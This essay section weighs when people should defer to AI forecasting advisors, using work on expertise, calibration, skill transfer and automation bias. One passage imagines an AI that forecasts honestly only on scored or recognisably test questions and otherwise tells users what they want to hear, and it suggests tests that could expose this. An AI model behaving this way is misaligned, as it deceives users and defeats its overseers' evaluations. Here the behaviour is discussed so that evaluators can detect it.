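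A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he might have caught the first expert's mistakes. Suppose the first expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so she is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. If a colleague endorses whatever she does, the ratio for their joint endorsement is still four. Goldman proves that the same holds for a colleague who follows her only 40% of the time, provided he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. But if he agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio rises to 7.2. For the same reason, agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence when they share errors, as discussed in the previous section.

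Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a question that only experts can answer at one time can be easy for anyone later. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the same person keeps getting such questions right in advance, a novice can infer that this person has special knowledge, even if the novice lacks it. The inference is strongest when there were many possible answers, as with the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the moon. Yes-or-no forecasts are much easier to get right by luck, so a forecaster who makes them needs a long record.

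Goldman concedes that novices rarely have experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't find out how often an expert witness has been right. People choosing an AI forecaster are better off in this respect, because outsiders have scored some systems on hundreds of questions.

*Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, calls judging experts by their track record a black-box assessment, because it ignores how they reach conclusions. The alternative is to examine their reasoning, which is useful when the record is incomplete. Reading a language model's written reasons isn't enough, because, as described earlier, they can leave out knowledge that affected the forecast.

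### Treating an advisor as an expert

In probability theory, you treat an advisor as an expert on a question if learning that its probability is *x* makes yours *x* as well:

P(event | advisor gives *x*) = *x*

This sense of the word goes back to the philosopher Haim Gaifman. If you treat a weather forecaster as an expert and she gives a 60% chance of rain, you also give 60%.

The rule works badly if you know something the advisor doesn't. For this case, Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes an advisor's judgment from her information. If you defer completely to her judgment, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your evidence. You may have to guess what a human advisor would believe, but with an AI advisor you can often add the evidence to the prompt and ask again.

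The rule also fails if the advisor is unsure whether its own probabilities are the expert ones. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can follow the rule on every question while allowing that the expert may have this doubt. Suppose an advisor is only 70% confident that its probabilities are the expert's. If you assume that they are the expert's, you must be 100% confident of that, so you can't also adopt the advisor's 70%, as the rule requires.

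They propose instead that you defer to an advisor if you would rather have any decision made with its opinions than with your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and prove that this standard is equivalent to expecting the advisor's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

When deference covers only some questions, an AI advisor can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose you would answer 50% to every question in some set, while a cautious advisor gives 60% to events that happen 70% of the time and 40% to events that happen 30% of the time. If you know this, you shouldn't adopt its 60%, because the right figure is 70%. But you should still be happy to let it bet for you, because it would do at least as well as you at any price. If a contract that pays $1 when one of the more likely events happens costs 55 cents,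 the advisor would buy it and gain 15 cents on average, while you would decline. At 65 cents, neither of you would buy, so you would both miss a small profit.

If you plan to hand over decisions, an overconfident advisor is more dangerous than an overcautious one. If it gives 80% to events that happen 70% of the time, it will pay 75 cents for contracts that are worth 70 cents on average, and you would have done better to decide for yourself. With a long enough record, you can correct either fault by replacing each forecast with the frequency at which such forecasts came true, but only for the kinds of questions the record covers.

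### Calibrated on average, wrong on your question

A calibration record describes a class of questions, whereas you want to know about one. Suppose an advisor has given a probability of 90% to 1,000 events, and 900 of them happened. That looks perfect, but the total could break down like this:

| Subject | Forecasts of 90% | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine economic and political questions | 950 | 880 | 93% |
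| New technologies | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If the advisor now gives 90% to an event involving a new technology, your probability should be close to 40%. The overall record supports the 90% only if you have no reason to think your question differs from a typical one in the class.

Testers can find such a weakness by scoring each subject separately, but only in subjects that the test includes and has enough questions on. Dorst and colleagues therefore distinguish global deference, which covers every question, from local deference, which covers only some. For example, you may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

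### Where skill can develop

To judge whether a new subject belongs in the same class, it helps to know how the advisor could have become good at it. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions:

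- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen.
- The person must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Fire commanders meet both conditions, because a building gives signs that it is about to collapse and commanders soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers don't, because market prices already reflect any public information that would help. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that expertise differs from intelligence because expertise has to come from experience with accurate feedback. So an advisor that reasons brilliantly may still lack expertise in a subject where nobody has had such feedback.

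Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Their short-term successes can make them overconfident about their long-term judgments. AI forecasters are in much the same position, because developers train and test them mostly on questions that resolve within months.

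These conditions are about human intuition, and a language model doesn't learn as a fire commander does. It can use base rates and apply the same method every time. Kahneman and Klein accept that consistency helps. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple statistical methods beat human judgment in 63 and did worse in only eight. The methods did well partly because many of the tasks were so noisy that people judged inconsistently.

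But statistical methods need conditions of their own, including a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and circumstances that won't soon change. A campaign for an AI treaty offers none of these. A language model is more flexible because it can reason from loosely similar cases, but it still needs a way to determine which similarities matter.

The 25-year study in the previous section found some skill in forecasting slow-moving matters, so Kahneman and Klein go too far when they call long-term political forecasting impossible. Their warning is more convincing for subjects that change quickly.

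Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An influential AI advisor could similarly build a false record if funders abandon the projects it rates poorly and those projects then fail for lack of money. A record from before people began acting on the forecasts is therefore better evidence.

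### Fields that outsiders can't check

In some subjects, outsiders can test almost nothing. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if ordinary people can recognise success in it, as when a mechanic gets a car to start, and subtle if they can't. Particle physics is subtle, but outsiders can check it indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. A subtle field with no such link to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where only experts can tell who the experts are. Nguyen thinks the likeliest examples are morality and art.

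AI strategy depends partly on forecasts that people can check, so it isn't a complete island. But the link is much looser than the one between particle physics and reactors, which would probably not work if the physics were badly wrong. An advisor could forecast elections, growth figures and chip sales well and still be badly wrong about whether a treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe. AI strategy better fits what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a field whose tests and links are very hard for outsiders to use.

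In such fields, people risk choosing an advisor using the same faulty judgment that made them need one. Someone who wrongly believes that a treaty would backfire will find an advisor more sensible for sharing that belief, and will then hold it more firmly. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap careful and honest people. AI advisors make this trap easier to fall into, because a user can try several systems or reword a question until an answer seems reasonable. Choosing the system and the wording before seeing any answers would help.

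### How far should the advice move you?

Since AI strategy lies outside the tested class, the user has to judge how likely the advisor's skill is to transfer. Let *t* be that probability. If the skill transfers, you should adopt the advisor's forecast. If it doesn't, the forecast tells you nothing and you should keep your own. Your answer should be:

*t* × (advisor's forecast) + (1 − *t*) × (your forecast without it)

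Suppose the advisor gives a 90% chance that some policy will work, and you would have said 30%. If you think there is a 50% chance that its skill transfers to this question, your estimate should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. You must judge that 50% chance after hearing the forecast, because an absurd forecast is evidence that the skill hasn't transferred.

Now suppose the advisor gets another thousand short-range questions right. How much this changes *t* depends on how much more likely those successes were if the skill transfers than if it doesn't. An advisor whose skill is purely short-range would also have got them right, so the ratio is close to 1. The table assumes a ratio of 1.1, and compares it with a test on long-range questions that have few precedents. An advisor has an 80% chance of passing this test if its skill transfers and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

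| New evidence | How much likelier if skill transfers | Chance that skill transfers | Your forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 60% |
| A thousand more short-range successes | 1.1 times | 52% | 61% |
| Passes the test on unlike questions | 4 times | 80% | 78% |
| Fails that test | 0.25 times | 20% | 42% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a longer record of the same kind adds so little evidence here. Early successes matter more because they also help rule out luck. Once luck is no longer a serious explanation, further successes are mainly what we would expect under either view.

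A very low forecast from an advisor you half trust can at most halve your estimate, so it can't by itself show that a project is hopeless. Suppose a campaigner would have given the AI treaty a 10% chance, and an AI forecaster gives it 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the AI's track record carries over to this question, the campaigner should average the two forecasts and estimate 5.5%, which is more than five times the AI's figure. Even a forecast of zero would lower the campaigner's estimate only to 5%.

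Transfer is probably a matter of degree. An advisor might keep some of its skill but become overconfident, so that events it gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time. If you think full, partial and no transfer are equally likely, your estimate is the average of 90%, 70% and 30%, or about 63%. The calculation works for any number of possibilities, but nobody has measured how likely each one is for AI strategy.

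### Is there such a thing as general judgment?

The best argument for deferring to an AI advisor more widely is that a system with skill in many different fields probably has good judgment in general. If it forecasts elections, court rulings, takeovers and epidemics well, a general ability to weigh evidence is a more natural explanation than separate expertise in each. People reason this way when they ask a wise friend about an unfamiliar problem.

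Suppose testers have tried an advisor in eight fields that were new to it, and its skill carried over every time. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of how often this happens, puts the probability that its skill will carry over to a ninth at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. In the earlier example, your forecast would rise from 60% to 84%.

But the eight fields may be less varied than they look. Testers choose questions that resolve soon, have clear answers and usually have precedents. If the AI's skill depends on those features, the eight successes should count as something closer to one. With one success, the rule gives 67%, and your forecast is 70%. Even that is too high if the ninth field lacks the features the others share, because the rule applies only when all the fields come from the same pool.

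Two results from earlier sections also suggest that AI systems' skills are patchy. General models couldn't pick the better of two AI research ideas, and the best ordinary forecaster in the Freeciv advice test gave harmful advice. Both tests were narrow, but the results fit Kahneman and Klein's view that patchy expertise is normal.

A defender of wider deference can answer that human strategists have no record on these questions either, and that by Dorst and colleagues' standard the advisor needs only to be better than you. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an AI advisor as unproven and then trusts their own equally unproven opinion, but it doesn't show that the advisor is better. Where nobody has any skill, a confident advisor can easily do worse than a person whose forecasts stay close to 50%.

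Testers could make the argument much stronger by measuring how the advisor's skill declines as precedents become rarer and forecasts extend further ahead. Before seeing any forecasts, people would rate each question in a live test by how many precedents it has and how far in the future it will resolve. Testers would then compare the advisor with a simple base-rate forecast at each rating level. If the advisor's lead stayed the same as precedents became rarer, it would be reasonable to expect some skill on questions with almost no precedents. If the lead shrank from 0.05 on the Brier scale to 0.01, there would be little reason to expect any skill on those questions. The test would still leave out questions that never resolve.

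### Honest when nobody checks

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the advisor reports its best estimate. A record of accurate answers shows that a system did so where developers rewarded accuracy and testers checked the answers, but neither condition holds for many strategic questions.

Goldman treats interests and biases as separate evidence because they can make even a knowledgeable expert unreliable. An expert may lie, but an interest can also distort a sincere opinion. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader with no other way to choose should trust the nonprofit studies more.

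The same caution applies when a company's AI system gives advice about regulating AI companies. The system may have no interests of its own, but its developer has a stake in the regulations and chose how to train it. An excellent record of forecasting elections is weak evidence that this advice is unbiased, because the company had no reason to want the election forecasts biased.

A system's honesty can vary from question to question even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer rewards accurate probabilities on questions that resolve, and users' approval on everything else. The system could learn to forecast carefully when a question has a deadline and precise resolution rules, and otherwise to tell people what they want to hear. Its benchmark scores would accurately reflect how it forecasts questions that resolve, but not how it answers a minister who asks whether her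 plan is wise.

The problem is worse if the system can tell a test from real use. A system that is honest only in tests would produce the same test record as one that is always honest, so even a million scored forecasts wouldn't distinguish them. Longer records barely help with transfer, and they don't help at all here unless the system sometimes fails to recognise a test.

Testers could check for such failures by hiding questions that will later resolve inside ordinary conversations, then comparing the system's answers with those it gives when the same questions are marked as a benchmark. They could also tell the system which answer the user hopes for and see whether its probability changes. A system that passed would deserve more trust, though testers can score accuracy only on questions that eventually resolve.

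Doubts about an advisor's honesty reduce the weight you give its advice, just as doubts about its skill do. If you think there is a 50% chance that the skill transfers and, if it does, an 80% chance that the system reports its honest view, you would give the advice a weight of 40%. Your forecast in the earlier example then falls from 60% to 54%.

### Grades of reliance

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the user plans to do with the advice:

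| Grade | What the user does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Weighs the forecast and its reasons alongside other evidence | Some skill on roughly similar questions, and no strong sign of bias |
| Default within a tested class | Adopts the forecast unless there is a specific reason not to | A good live record on the same kind of question, over several periods, at least as good as the user's best alternative |
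| Delegation | Lets the system decide, and perhaps act | All of the above, plus a record of good decisions, no costly overconfidence, and the same behaviour in real use as in tests |

An advisor can be useful as one input even if the user gives its probability no weight. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. An AI advisor could suggest reasons too, and the team could check each one for itself. For example, if the advisor points out that a treaty draft has no way to inspect data centres, anyone can confirm this by reading the draft. The advisor doesn't need a track record for this, because the team doesn't have to defer to it.

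Using an advisor as the default requires a clear boundary around the class of questions it was tested on. If a forecaster was tested on economic figures up to three months ahead, that class includes next quarter's inflation but not inflation in 2040. The user should set the boundary in advance, because they may be tempted to stretch it when an answer is convenient. They should also decide in advance what would justify overruling the advisor, such as news it hasn't seen. Surprise alone isn't enough, since a user who overrules every surprising answer isn't really treating the advisor as the default.

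Before delegating to an AI advisor, clients need evidence about its decisions, which testers can collect only where they can find out how the alternatives would have turned out. For example, testers could invest small sums in takeovers on the system's recommendations and compare the profits with those from a simple rule. That record wouldn't justify letting the system choose a company's strategy. Delegating is also safer when decisions are small, frequent and reversible, because the client can find a fault before it does much damage.

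People still have to monitor the system at the last two grades, and a good record makes that harder. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, an effect called automation bias. A user who has seen 200 good forecasts may not look closely at the 201st, even if it is the first about an unfamiliar subject. As a precaution, someone can record an independent forecast on a random sample of questions before seeing the system's answer. This maintains the person's skill and shows whether the system still forecasts better than the person.

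The record also belongs to one version of the system, so when a developer replaces the model, users need to know how much of the old record still counts. Goldman thinks it reasonable to expect people trained by proven experts to have similar skill, though he notes that some experts pass on their skill better than others. A new model from the same developer deserves similar credit, which may be enough to use it as one input straight away. Users should wait for its own live results before making it the default or letting it make decisions.
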